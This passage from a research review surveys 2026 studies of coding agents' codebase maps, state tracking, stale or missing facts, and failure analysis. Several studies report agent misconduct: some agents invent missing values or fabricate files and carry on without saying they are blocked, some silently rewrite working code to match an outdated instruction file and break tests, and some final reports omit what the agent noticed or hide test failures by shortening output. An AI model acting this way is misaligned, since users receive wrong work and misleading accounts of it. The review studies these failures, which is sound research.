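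Sapunov compares the links in each map with the true ones. A link counts only if the source file, target file and type are all correct. Precision is the share of reported links that are correct, and recall is the share of true links that the map includes. The F1 score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A high F1 requires both. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported no false links but included only 14% of the true ones, so its F1 was 0.24. These are the averages over the three codebases:

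| Explorer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Simple program: configuration files first, then imports | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Simple program: random files | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| Simple program: imports only | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
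| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

The simple programs use no language model and extract import statements with a parser. Only GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat the best of them, and all four Gemini models did worse than the one that opens files at random. The models opened only 11 to 15 files on average, so the budget explains some of the missing links, but it can't explain the differences between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro opened 12 files and reported 12% of the imports, while the random explorer opened 13 and reported 55%.

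The two best models had different strengths and some of the same gaps:

| Type of link | Share of all links | GPT-5.3-Codex found | Claude Sonnet 4.6 found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import | about 67% | 69% | 56% |
| Call to another module | about 17% | 15% | 15% |
| Loaded through configuration | about 9% | 100% | 100% |
| Data flow | about 7% | 31% | 0% |

These two models found all the links that following imports does not reveal, as did the program that starts by opening configuration files. The models did much worse on calls, although some of those misses may be due to labeling, because a module that calls another usually imports it as well.

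### Maps that lose correct links

Because the model has to report its map every three actions, the reports also show whether it keeps what it has found. Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 peaked at about 0.33 after nine actions. The model then lost 12 correct links between two consecutive reports. If its precision was still perfect at the peak, an F1 of 0.33 means about 15 links in a codebase of this size, so 12 links would be most of a typical map.

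Gemini 3 Flash listed only the three to five modules it had looked at most recently. Gemini 3.1 Pro steadily accumulated links on one codebase but ended with none on another. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash never lost a correct link. Sapunov suggests that the unstable models write a new summary at each request instead of updating the previous one.

In these runs, a model's earlier maps stayed in its context. Sapunov also tried asking for a single map at the end, and asking for maps as usual but removing each from the context afterwards.

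| Condition | GPT-5.3-Codex | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier maps stay in context | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| One map at the end | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Earlier maps removed | 0.46 | 0.40 |

GPT-5.3-Codex scored 14 points higher with its earlier maps in context than with only a final map, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's score did not improve. The size of GPT-5.3-Codex's gain is uncertain because there were only three codebases, and its scores with only a final map varied by about 25 points between them. Keeping the earlier maps did help Gemini 2.5 Flash find architectural rules, raising its score on that measure from 0.27 to 0.52.

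Surprisingly, when Sapunov gave GPT-5.3-Codex every file at once, its F1 was only 0.46, 22 points below its score when it explored for itself. Sapunov attributes this to information overload, but a model that receives all the files writes only one map, so it has no earlier maps to build on. The fairer comparison is with GPT-5.3-Codex when it explored and wrote one map at the end. It scored 0.54 that way, and the 8-point gap is well within the variation between codebases. Gemini 2.5 Flash did far better with all the files, scoring 0.70.

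### A reported picture and a held one

Sapunov observed that Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped listing 12 links, which doesn't establish that it forgot them. The picture a model reports when asked can differ from the picture it holds, meaning whatever it represents and can use when it acts. A model may know about a link and leave it out of a long list, or it may copy a link from an earlier report without being able to use it. Even Gemini 2.5 Flash's stability is ambiguous, because its previous map was in its context and it could have copied the old entries and added new ones.

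Sapunov's results depend heavily on how the request is written. In an earlier version of the experiment, every model scored zero on architectural rules. After Sapunov explained what each field of the report meant and added worked examples, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.78. The models were the same, so the zeros were almost no evidence of how well they understood the rules. The new scores rely on lenient matching and stay near zero if every field has to match exactly.

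Scores for links are less sensitive to the prompt, but the new prompt still raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's F1 by 14 points. When Sapunov examined 40 of that model's wrong links, only two were invented. In 45%, the model confused the types of link, for example by reporting both an import and a call where the benchmark's answer had only one of them. Another 22% involved files that the benchmark doesn't count as modules.

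Asking a model for a map of a codebase can also change the picture that the map is supposed to measure. On one codebase, the more structured request exposed gaps in GPT-5.3-Codex's map. The model then opened four more modules, and its F1 rose from 0.39 to 0.64.

Evidence from outside programming suggests that a model's answers often understate the information in its activations. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) tested open-weight models on games with hidden information, including a simple form of poker. The researchers asked the models about hidden facts, such as an opponent's card, and trained probes to read the same facts from the models' activations. The probes were more accurate than the models' answers in four of five comparisons. As with the probes on code, this doesn't establish that the models used the information.

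An agent can also report the current state correctly and still choose a worse action. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes a grid task in which agents reported six facts about the current state as they worked. In 161 cases an agent's preferred action changed from the best one to a worse one, and in 66 of those all six reports stayed correct.

When a model's map of a codebase collapses, a researcher could ask about each missing link separately or set a task that depends on it. If Gemini 2.5 Pro had left the link to `mod_a.py` out of its map but still refused to delete the file, it would have retained the link without reporting it. Sapunov hasn't tried this and describes the results as preliminary. They come from one run per model and codebase, with one prompt and one kind of architecture, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

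### Keeping a record of edits

*RefactorBench* (Gautam, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on the changes they make to a codebase, without asking them to map it. Its 100 tasks involve restructuring code in nine popular Python projects, including Django and Flask. The reference solutions change 4.3 files on average, and the tests check the structure of the code in each place that needs an edit. With the standard instructions, an agent based on GPT-4 solved 22% of the tasks. A developer with five minutes per task solved 87%. None of the baseline agents solved a task that required changes to more than six files.

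The researchers then changed the harness to show the agent a record of all its previous edits before every action. This improved task success by an average of 43.9% in relative terms, so an agent that had solved 22% of tasks would solve about 32%.

The original harness limits what this result shows about the model's own memory. It showed the model only its last five steps, and an average run took more than 50. The model couldn't see most of its own edits, so the record restored information the harness had removed. In a separate test, the researchers gave a model a growing list of changes to 15 preferences, with the full history in the prompt. Its errors in stating the final preferences grew roughly in proportion to the number of changes. That test does point to a weakness in tracking state, at least in models of that period. In a later conference poster, Gautam and colleagues reported 76%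 for a custom agent with what they call "reasoning oversight", compared with 31% for an updated version of the original agent.

A stronger agent gains less from a record. Zou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *StateHarness*, added one to Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 5. The agent recorded its current hypothesis, its findings, the links it had discovered and its unfinished work. Before certain edits, the harness also searched for callers, tests and documents that the change might affect. The researchers strung RefactorBench tasks together into chains on the same codebase:

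| Measure | Claude Code | With the record |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 77.9% | 81.4% |
| Whole chains completed | 29.4% | 35.3% |
| Related imports updated | 82.7% | 94.4% |
| Related calls updated | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Related documentation updated | 90.9% | 100% |

The percentages for whole chains match 5 and 6 out of 17, so that gain may come from a single chain. The clearest improvement is in the imports and documentation that an agent has to return to after the main edit. On another benchmark, in which agents fix a series of bugs in one codebase, the share of bugs fixed rose from 35.1% to 39.5%, but the number of previously passing tests that broke also rose, from 16 to 23.

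An agent may record a problem correctly and still not fix it. In one run, an agent reproducing a compression method noticed that its results didn't match the targets. It wrote this down, added that the method might need more calibration, and stopped without calibrating it further.

### What a successor has to rediscover

An agent that takes over someone else's unfinished work has the code but no record of how it got that way. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) measured the effect of this missing record. They started an agent on 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, interrupted it at up to three points per task, such as after its first edit or its first test result, and had another agent continue from the same files. Besides the files, the second agent received either nothing, the full log of the first agent's work, a free-form summary, or notes with fixed fields for what had changed,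 test results and what remained uncertain.

With Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B as both the first agent and the successor, the results over 181 interruptions were:

| What the successor received | Median events | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Files only | 99 | 46.4% |
| Files and full log | 41 | 52.5% |
| Files and summary | 53 | 51.4% |
| Files and structured notes | 55 | 50.8% |

Across three successor models, the log or notes cut the median number of events (agent actions or tool results) by 20% to 59%. The effect on success was smaller and varied more between models. The full log raised the solved rate by 6 or 7 points for two models and by 15 for the third, Devstral. In about a third of the interruptions, the first agent had already solved the task, so the successor only had to avoid breaking the solution.

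Successors with only the files had to work out what the first agent had changed and why, rerun tests it had already run, and decide whether leftover scratch files mattered. They had the most extra work after a failed test and a first attempt at a repair, because the files contained the repair but no record of the failure that prompted it. We would expect this from Naur's argument that code alone doesn't preserve its builders' reasons. But the modest gains in success suggest that these agents could often rebuild enough of the picture from the code. The models were all small, with 24 to 31 billion parameters, and a stronger successor might need fewer steps to catch up.

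Notes can also mislead. When the work was unfinished, they slightly lowered the solved rate for one successor, Gemma. KC and Budathoki attribute cases like this to notes that leave out crucial evidence and successors that rely on them too heavily.

### Revising the picture when the code changes

Theory of Code Space includes a test that changes the codebase partway through and counts how many of the affected entries an agent corrects. It also has a control in which the agent sees evidence of a change that never happened, to catch models that revise too readily. Sapunov hasn't yet published results from either.

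Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, ran a simpler test. In their opening example, an agent maintaining a shop reads that orders of 100 or more ship free. Someone then lowers the threshold to 50 without telling the agent. Asked about an order of 60, the agent says that it doesn't qualify. For the main experiment, the researchers changed files after an agent had read them and then checked its answers to 40 questions against the new contents:

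| What the harness did after a file changed | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 15 | 24 |
| Named the changed file | 26 | 23 | 31 |
| Made the agent view the change before answering | 36 | 31 | 38 |
| Updated or removed the old text | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The first row doesn't show a failure to revise, since the agents had no sign that anything had changed. The second row is stronger evidence of one, because Claude Sonnet 5 could have reopened the file named in the alert but still gave 14 wrong answers. However, the files contained general-knowledge text rather than code, and the agents had no shell or tests that might have exposed the mistake. The last row suggests that a harness can avoid much of the problem by keeping the context current. *CORVUS* (2026) describes a harness for coding agents that, at every step, refreshes the files an agent has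 selected.

Past success can also keep an agent from using current information. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) had agents use a calendar tool, then renamed its `attendees` field to `guests`. The tool's new definition was in the agents' context. Across this and similar visible changes, agents that had used the old version succeeded 49% of the time, while agents with no earlier experience succeeded at least 88% of the time. The tool accepted outdated requests and ignored the unknown field, so the agents saw no error. The tests used small services rather than codebases, and none of the six models was a leading one.

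An agent can also notice a change and still act on the old information. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 Python projects whose instruction files contradicted the code. In one, the file told agents to report messages with `print`, but every module used `logging`. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5.5, pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs. In those runs, 86% of its choices followed the file anyway. After Xu and Wu added one sentence giving existing code priority, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-6 Sol, followed the code's convention in 91% of choices. Claude Code evidently had a correct picture of the code, and its choices depended on which source it treated as authoritative.

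Agents recover much better when outdated information leads to a visible error. Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, studied three instructions from real projects that named files or folders the developers had since moved. One was a test command, which agents ran in 78 of 80 runs even though its folder no longer existed. They usually found the right path within a few more calls, and they fixed the bug in nearly every run. But none corrected the instruction, so the next agent would start with the same false information. The error was also sometimes easy to miss. In 19 of Claude Sonnet 5.5's 40 runs with the outdated command, its first check of the fix ran no tests. Agents had also shortened the command's output in a way that hid the failure and made the command appear to succeed.

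Sometimes an agent's tools give it an inconsistent picture of the code. *Revision-Consistent Code Context for Agents That Edit Their Environment* (Shi, 2026) gives an example in which an edit renames a function and updates the code that calls it. A code-search tool then returns the new source with a list of calls that still uses the old name. The source and the list were each correct at some point, but never at the same time. Two existing tools returned this kind of mismatch in all 30 trials of a rename, though Shi queried one of them before running the manual update it requires. Shi's own tool never did. An agent relying on such a result could go looking for a broken call that doesn't exist.

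The same problem arises when several agents edit one codebase, because each may rely on code that another is changing. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (2026) tested this with tasks built around 12 Django helper functions, designed so that two agents' changes would each work separately but might conflict when combined. The changes conflicted in 97% of cases, and giving an agent accurate information about the other's change resolved 82% of the failures. Because the tasks were designed to produce conflicts, the 97% doesn't show how often conflicts happen in ordinary work.

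## What agents do when a needed fact is missing or contradicted

An edit to one file often depends on a fact stored in another, such as the new name of a function or the unit a program uses for prices. The agent may never have seen that fact, or two sources may disagree about it. In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) ran experiments that supplied, withheld or contradicted such facts.

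### Counting the missing facts

In their account, a fact can reach an agent in two ways. It can be in the context, because the agent read it or the harness supplied it, or it can be in the model's parametric memory. The facts that an edit needs and that neither source covers make up its "coherence debt":

$$D(e_i) = \left| C_i \setminus (R_i \cup K) \right|$$

$C_i$ is the set of facts that edit $e_i$ needs, $R_i$ is the set of facts in the context when the model makes the edit, and $K$ is the set of facts the model remembers. The debt is the number of facts in $C_i$ that are in neither $R_i$ nor $K$.

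The researchers' test tasks use groups of three linked files. A simplified group might look like this:

```python
# secret.py
SALT = 412

# first.py: LIMIT must be SALT + 3, written as a number
LIMIT = 415

# second.py: TOTAL must be twice LIMIT, written as a number
TOTAL = 830
```

An agent needs the value of `SALT` and the two rules to write `second.py`. If its instructions contain the rules but it hasn't opened `secret.py`, its debt is 1 because the value of `SALT` is missing. Opening the file reduces the debt to 0. Training can't supply an arbitrary number like 412, so it has to come from the context. No import connects the two files, so a map of the codebase built from imports would miss the link.

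The debt is hard to calculate outside tasks like these, because nobody has a complete list of the facts that a real edit depends on, and two correct patches for the same bug can depend on different facts.

### Libraries the models had never seen

Mohammadi and colleagues invented four programming libraries so that models couldn't rely on memory, then asked models to update code from version 1 of each library to version 2. In the Python library, for example, `strict = True` becomes `mode = 'strict'`. Each task has three files to edit and 12 requirements that a script can check.

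When models received a description of the task but no files or tools, none of the 154 attempts met any of the 12 requirements. When the prompt also contained the change log and the original files, 299 of 300 attempts met at least nine requirements, and 213 met all 12.

Neither result is surprising, and the researchers treat both mainly as calibration. But with a fifth invented library, models could fill in some of the missing information from memory. The library's new interface resembles common patterns in Rust and Elm, and models usually met three of its 12 requirements by analogy with those patterns.

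The researchers then used Pydantic, a real Python library for validating data. Without any files, 32 of 36 attempts passed the same 53 of 79 tests. After they renamed the library and its functions, 66 of 70 attempts, from seven different models, passed the same 24 tests. The researchers conclude that the models remember Pydantic only up to the same point. The structure of the tests could also explain some of the agreement. In a related experiment, heavily renamed code often failed to import, and every attempt that failed this way got the same score.

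That related experiment says more about consistency. The researchers supplied new names for 5, 10 or 19 of Pydantic's symbols and checked which names the agents used over 52 trials:

| Symbols renamed | Used only the new name | Mixed the new and old names |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30% | 8% |
| 10 | 18% | 35% |
| 19 | 18% | 39% |

In the remaining cases, agents mostly kept the old name, and when at least ten names had changed they sometimes invented a third name. A file that uses two names for one thing fits neither version of the library, so this is internal inconsistency and not just reliance on memory. It also shows that supplying a fact is not always enough, since the agents had the new names but their memory contained competing ones.

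### One missing fact breaks one part

To find out whether a gap in one place disrupts an agent's other work, Mohammadi and colleagues gave agents eight of the three-file groups at once. Each group has four tests, so if the damage simply adds up, withholding the secret number from $m$ groups should leave $32 - 4m$ tests passing. They ran six trials at each level:

| Numbers withheld | Predicted passes | Average passes |
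|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 32.0 |
| 2 | 24 | 24.0 |
| 4 | 16 | 16.7 |
| 6 | 8 | 8.0 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.0 |

In a second version, the researchers either deleted the file containing the number or replaced it with a useless file of the same length. The median number of passing tests matched the prediction exactly at every level. The researchers hid the tests from the agents, because the tests contain the answers, and chose the incomplete groups at random. Agents that met two broken groups in a row at the start tended to conclude that all the groups were broken and stop.

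The agents kept working correctly on the complete groups and didn't confuse one group's number with another's. But the groups don't depend on one another, so a wrong number in one couldn't make another's tests fail. Missing facts could do wider damage in ordinary software, where dozens of files may depend on a single fact.

More effort didn't make up for missing facts. With half the numbers withheld, five combinations of model and harness each got 50% to 53% of the work right. With nothing withheld, all five got 100% right, although Claude Haiku used 5.7 million input tokens and Claude Opus used about 460,000.

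Another experiment tested whether agents forget facts during a long session. The researchers stated sixteen coding rules once, in a document, then gave an agent up to 96 unrelated tasks, one at a time. In all seven runs, the longest of which reached about 140,000 tokens, the agent followed every rule on every task without reopening the document. Distance within a prompt didn't matter either. Claude Sonnet solved all 24 problems even when 128,000 characters of filler separated the fact from the instruction that needed it, but solved none when the fact was absent.

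These results suggest that agents can work consistently once they have the facts. If an agent's picture of a project kept shifting, it would probably drop some rules as the session went on, or let trouble with one group spread to the others. The models whose maps of codebases lost correct links had to list everything they knew, whereas these agents only had to apply each fact when they needed it.

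However, the tests were easy. A script could check the sixteen rules from the form of the code, and the agent could copy the style of its own earlier files, which all followed the rules. None of the rules changed partway through. The sessions were also too short to push the original statement of the rules out of the context, so they don't show what happens when a harness replaces it with a summary.

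When several agents divide a task, some may lack facts they need even if one of them has read everything. On a migration with tightly linked parts, Codex succeeded in 2 of 6 runs when it split the work among subagents and in 3 of 3 when it didn't. On independent fixes, it succeeded every time either way. There are too few runs for a firm conclusion, but the results are what we would expect if each subagent had only some of the facts it needed.

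### Invented values and files

Mohammadi and colleagues also deleted all eight files of secret numbers and recorded what each agent did. Without them, an agent couldn't complete the work correctly, so the best response was to report the problem.

| Model and harness | Reported being blocked | Created a missing file | Otherwise went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus in Claude Code | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
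| Claude Fable in Claude Code | 6 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Claude Sonnet in Claude Code | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Claude Haiku in Claude Code | 1 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| GPT-5 in Codex CLI | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| GLM-5.2 in opencode | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

When agents went ahead without the missing information, they guessed values or left placeholders. In one trial, an agent created all eight missing files, made up a number for each and carried on.

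An agent that invents a missing value can produce code that is consistent but wrong. If it writes `SALT = 500` in a new `secret.py` and derives the other two values correctly, the three files are consistent, and another agent that opened the project later would have no reason to doubt the number.

The samples are small, and because GPT-5 ran only in Codex CLI, the harness could explain its result. But the four Claude models shared a harness, and the number of times they reported being blocked ranged from one to eight in eight trials, so the model matters. In a separate set of 96 trials, Haiku reported being blocked 13.5% of the time, close to its rate in the table.

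These agents had no dedicated way to ask for the missing number. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) gave agents a tool that answers questions. They removed or obscured three to five facts in each of 300 software and database tasks, such as the value a parser should return when it fails. The agent could get each fact back by asking a question about it. These are the results for software tasks, counting a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded:

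| Model | Solved with all the facts | Solved when it had to ask | Missing facts it asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% |

The fall in solved tasks exaggerates the weakness, because an agent needed every missing fact to solve a task. The last column is a better measure, but even there, none of these models asked about much more than a third of the missing facts.

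Agents sometimes notice that information is missing and go ahead anyway. Trinh and colleagues report that in 45% of the cases where Claude failed to act in line with the request, its reasoning recognized that it was stuck, but it still submitted an answer. They also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by rewarding it for relevant questions. The model asked better questions and solved more tasks, and training on database tasks alone improved its questions on software tasks. At least some of the guessing therefore comes from how developers train models, and better training can reduce it.

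Harness design helps too. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that giving agents a tool to hand blocked tasks to a person cut the share of runs that used up their budget from 34.0% to 6.7%.

An agent's final report is a poor guide to what it noticed, so a user who sees no mention of a missing fact can't assume that the agent was unaware of it. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents correctly answered 93.6% of questions about the state of their tasks, while readers who had only the agents' reports could answer 52.0%.

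### When a document contradicts the code

A project can also contain two conflicting versions of a fact. Mohammadi and colleagues built projects whose written standard contradicted the existing code on four or ten points. For example, the standard might require integer cents for money while the code used decimal fractions. In all 39 trials, agents followed the standard on every contested point. They did so even when the researchers swapped the two practices so that the standard required the worse one, so a general preference for good code can't explain the result.

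The formula gave a debt of zero in these trials because the agents had access to both versions of each fact. It measures whether a fact is available but doesn't account for which version the agent should believe, a limit the researchers acknowledge.

They then measured the cost of a bad standard. In each condition below, the score is the share of contested choices that agents made in the better way:

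| What the project contained | Better choices |
|---|---|
| A standard that required the better practice | 100% |
| No standard, and code that showed the better practice | 33% |
| A standard that required the worse practice, and code that showed the better one | 0% |

Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that an outdated standard is worse than none. But agents in the middle row learned little from the surrounding code, copying its better practice only a third of the time. The tasks also seem to have told agents to reread the standard, so agents that followed it were partly doing what the task asked. The researchers had to redo the middle condition because its tasks still contained the instruction to reread the standard after they had removed the document.

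Xu and Wu found that Claude Code usually pointed out such conflicts but followed the outdated instruction file anyway. Behavior was less uniform with newer models. Across both agents they tested, 90.1% of choices followed the file, but Claude Code followed it less than half the time on questions of money and configuration. Codex mentioned the conflict in only 2 of 80 replies. In 20 of the 80 runs, it changed working code to fit the file, which broke the project's original tests in 17 cases.

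Their explanation is that the harness presents the instruction file as an instruction, while the code reaches the model only as tool output. Developers train models to give tool output less authority, so that text hidden in a web page or file can't take control of an agent. The success of Xu and Wu's one-sentence fix is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it, because a direct order about which source to follow would probably work whatever the cause.

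Following the document can be right. A team that decides to replace `print` with `logging` may write the new rule first and change the code over the following months. The document and the code alone may not show which is out of date. If the agent reports the conflict instead of silently rewriting nine files, its user can decide which to follow.

Deleting an outdated instruction only partly fixes the problem. Mehtiyev and colleagues also ran their tasks with each outdated instruction corrected or deleted. One instruction described a procedure that used a folder that no longer existed. Agents used the old path in 55 of 80 runs with the outdated text and in none with the corrected text. When the text was deleted, they still used the old path in 20 of 80 runs, having guessed it from the structure of the code. A third instruction gave the former location of a file that none of the tasks needed,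 and no agent looked for it there.

### From constructed tasks to real repositories

To test their account on real software, Mohammadi and colleagues needed a substitute for the unknown set of required facts. They used the files that import the edited file $f$ or that it imports, written $N(f)$, and measured the share of them that the agent had read in its last $w$ tool events:

$$\rho_w(f) = \frac{|N(f) \cap \text{Read}_w|}{|N(f)|}$$

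This score predicted success on SWE-bench Verified no better than guessing, with an AUC of about 0.49 over 122 runs. An earlier version had an AUC above 0.92, but one of its terms depended on whether the run had succeeded. When the researchers removed that term, it no longer predicted success.

The score could fail even if the account is right. Models may have memorized popular repositories well enough not to read them, and a log of file reads doesn't show what a model has memorized. If an edit needs five facts, and the agent has read two, memorized two others and lacks one, a count based on the log would give three missing facts instead of one. Imports are also a poor guide to what an edit needs, since they captured only 40% of the true dependencies in the constructed tasks.

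The score was also misleading when agents created the missing files and read them back. It was a perfect 1.0, although none of the required facts existed. The researchers corrected this by ignoring files the agent had written. The SWE-bench result therefore doesn't refute their account, but it leaves that account without support from real repositories.

Instruction files such as `AGENTS.md` and `CLAUDE.md` offer a more direct test, because developers write them to supply facts about a project. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) measured their effect on 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python repositories. These are the percentages of tasks solved, each with a standard error of about 4 points:

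| Model | No instruction file | File generated by the agent | File from the developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2 | 65.2 | 70.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.2 | 68.1 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5.1 Mini | 54.3 | 50.7 | 55.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7 | 47.1 | 53.6 |

Neither kind of file made a statistically significant difference compared with no file. Generated files raised costs by 23% on these tasks. The agents responded to the instructions, using the package manager `uv` 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. Most of the files contained an overview of the codebase, but these overviews didn't help agents reach the relevant code sooner.

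This result is compatible with the jump from 0 of 154 to 299 of 300, because the invented libraries existed only in the prompt, while an agent in a real repository can usually find the same information in the code or the README. When Gloaguen and colleagues deleted all other documentation, generated instruction files raised success by an average of 2.7 points.

Facts about the particular task mattered much more. The researchers had a language model rewrite the issue descriptions in SWE-bench as precise specifications, which raised GPT-5.2's success rate from 57.0% to 70.8% and Qwen's from 30.3% to 46.9%. The model that wrote the specifications had seen the correct patches. It was told not to reveal the solution, but its specifications may still have included some helpful details from the patches.

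*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) also found no clear benefit from instruction files. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 53.3% of runs without a file and 55.6% with one, while GPT-5.5 passed 58.8% without and 56.9% with. With at most 17 tasks, the study had a more than 40% chance of missing even a 30-point effect.

Khatri examined the runs that came closest to passing and attributes their failures to a lack of skill rather than a lack of knowledge. In one, the agent had to keep an authentication token valid. It wrote code that retried after a failure, but the hidden tests required the program to renew the token in advance. If neither the task nor the repository specified this, the agent did lack knowledge of what the maintainers wanted, which a general guide to the project would be unlikely to contain.

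## Do these weaknesses explain failures in real coding work?

A wrong picture of the program is only one possible reason for an agent to fail at a task. The request may be unclear, the tests may be too weak to expose a mistake, or the agent's tools may malfunction. The agent may also search the wrong files or work on the wrong problem. Any of these can cause failure even if the model simulates code perfectly. An agent can also succeed when its model is bad at simulating code, because it can run the code instead.

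Some evidence supports several of these rival causes. Agents solved more SWE-bench issues when Gloaguen and colleagues gave them precise specifications, so unclear requests probably cause some failures. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) cites an earlier study in which agents had trouble reproducing faults. An agent that can't reproduce a fault has no good way to test its repair. Harnesses also have bugs, and Zhang, Dai and colleagues have studied the ones that users reported in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI.

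Researchers can't separate these causes using a success rate, so they read trajectories, the records of what an agent did and saw during each run. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026) describes a growing body of this work.

### The right functions and the wrong patch

Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Coherence Collapse*, compared 16,758 trajectories with reference patches, the fixes that each benchmark treats as correct. The runs came from seven models (two versions of GPT-5 and five of Alibaba's Qwen3 models) in three harnesses. Let $H^*$ be the set of functions that the reference patch changes and $\hat{H}$ the set that the agent's patch changes. The agent's edit recall is

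$$R_e = \frac{|H^* \cap \hat{H}|}{|H^*|}.$$

The researchers computed similar scores for the files an agent opened and the functions it read. If a failed run scored below 0.5 on any of the three scores, the earliest low score determined its category. The remaining runs had edited at least half of the right functions but still produced a wrong patch.

In two of the harnesses, SWE-Agent and OpenHands, 60% to 69% of the five strongest models' failures on SWE-bench Verified were of this last kind. The researchers also reran GPT-5 and, whenever it opened a file in the reference patch, told it that the file was relevant. This raised its success rate by only 4.6 points, from 66.0%, so finding the right code wasn't the main difficulty on these tasks.

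The same models failed differently on PolyBench Verified, a benchmark with 20 repositories in four programming languages. These are percentages of failed runs in SWE-Agent:

| Model | SWE-bench: missed the files or functions | SWE-bench: right functions, wrong patch | PolyBench: missed the files or functions | PolyBench: right functions, wrong patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11 | 68 | 60 | 31 |
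| GPT-5-mini | 17 | 69 | 58 | 33 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 20 | 67 | 68 | 21 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23 | 67 | 63 | 25 |
| Qwen3-235B | 25 | 65 | 64 | 25 |

In the remaining runs, the agent read the right functions but edited others. On PolyBench, most failures started with code that the agent never found or never read, as we would expect if agents build poor maps of codebases. SWE-bench may hide this weakness because it uses 12 Python repositories that models could know well from training. Kim and colleagues' headline figure comes from SWE-bench, so it may not hold for coding work in general.

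"The right functions" is also a generous description, since an agent that edits one of two required functions scores 0.5, which meets the cutoff. But this kind of failure was the most common one for all five models on SWE-bench whether the cutoff was 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7.

### What coherence collapse measures

Kim and colleagues then looked at 914 SWE-Agent runs on SWE-bench that edited the right functions but still failed. In 39.7% of these runs, the agent reached the right code, but its final patch abandoned or broke that progress. They call this coherence collapse. It accounts for 22.6% of all the SWE-Agent failures they classified. For GPT-5, it affected roughly 7% of all tasks.

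Most of these runs (266 of 363) were cases of "confused thrashing", in which the agent edited the right file at least three times and none of those edits survived in the final patch. In the other 97, the agent made an edit that shared more than half of its tokens with the reference patch, then later overwrote or damaged that edit. Five of those edits were identical to the reference patch.

The labels are rough. The researchers assigned them with a rule based on text overlap and the number of edits. By their definitions, every run in the group should have a final patch that changes the right functions, but some labels contradict this. Thrashing means that no edit to the file survived, and 16 runs are labeled "understood but no edit". The researchers acknowledge that they distinguish coherence collapse from "semantic error" (wrong logic in the right place) by the text of the edits, not by the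 mechanism behind them.

Coherence collapse can show that an agent lost its picture of the code, but an agent could also discard a good patch because it understood the code well. Suppose an agent fixes the receipts in the shop example by making `drop_cheapest` copy its caller's list instead of changing it, then notices that `checkout` relies on the old behavior. It undoes the edit and corrects the total inside `receipt` instead. If the reference patch copies the list, the rule could count this run as a collapse, although the agent's picture of the program has improved. To tell the two situations apart, researchers would have to compare what the agent wrote about the code before and after it dropped the edit.

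Coherence collapse occurred in 22% of the shortest quarter of these runs and 64% of the longest quarter, and thrashing accounted for nearly all of the difference. Agents losing track of their work would explain this pattern, but so would task difficulty, because hard tasks take longer and lead to more failed attempts. The share of runs in which an agent spoiled a nearly correct edit didn't change with length, so a full context window can't be the whole explanation.

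When Kim and colleagues resubmitted the five edits that matched the reference, all five passed the benchmark's tests. They conclude that a harness could save such patches by freezing an edit once it passes the existing tests. But they used the reference patch to pick these five. The original, faulty code often passes a project's existing tests too, so passing them is weak evidence that an edit should be frozen.

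### How runs in the terminal fail

In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied when a run goes wrong. They collected 3,843 trajectories from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and kept 1,794 for comparison, including 1,184 that had failed. The runs used three harnesses and seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the annotations, and two people checked each one.

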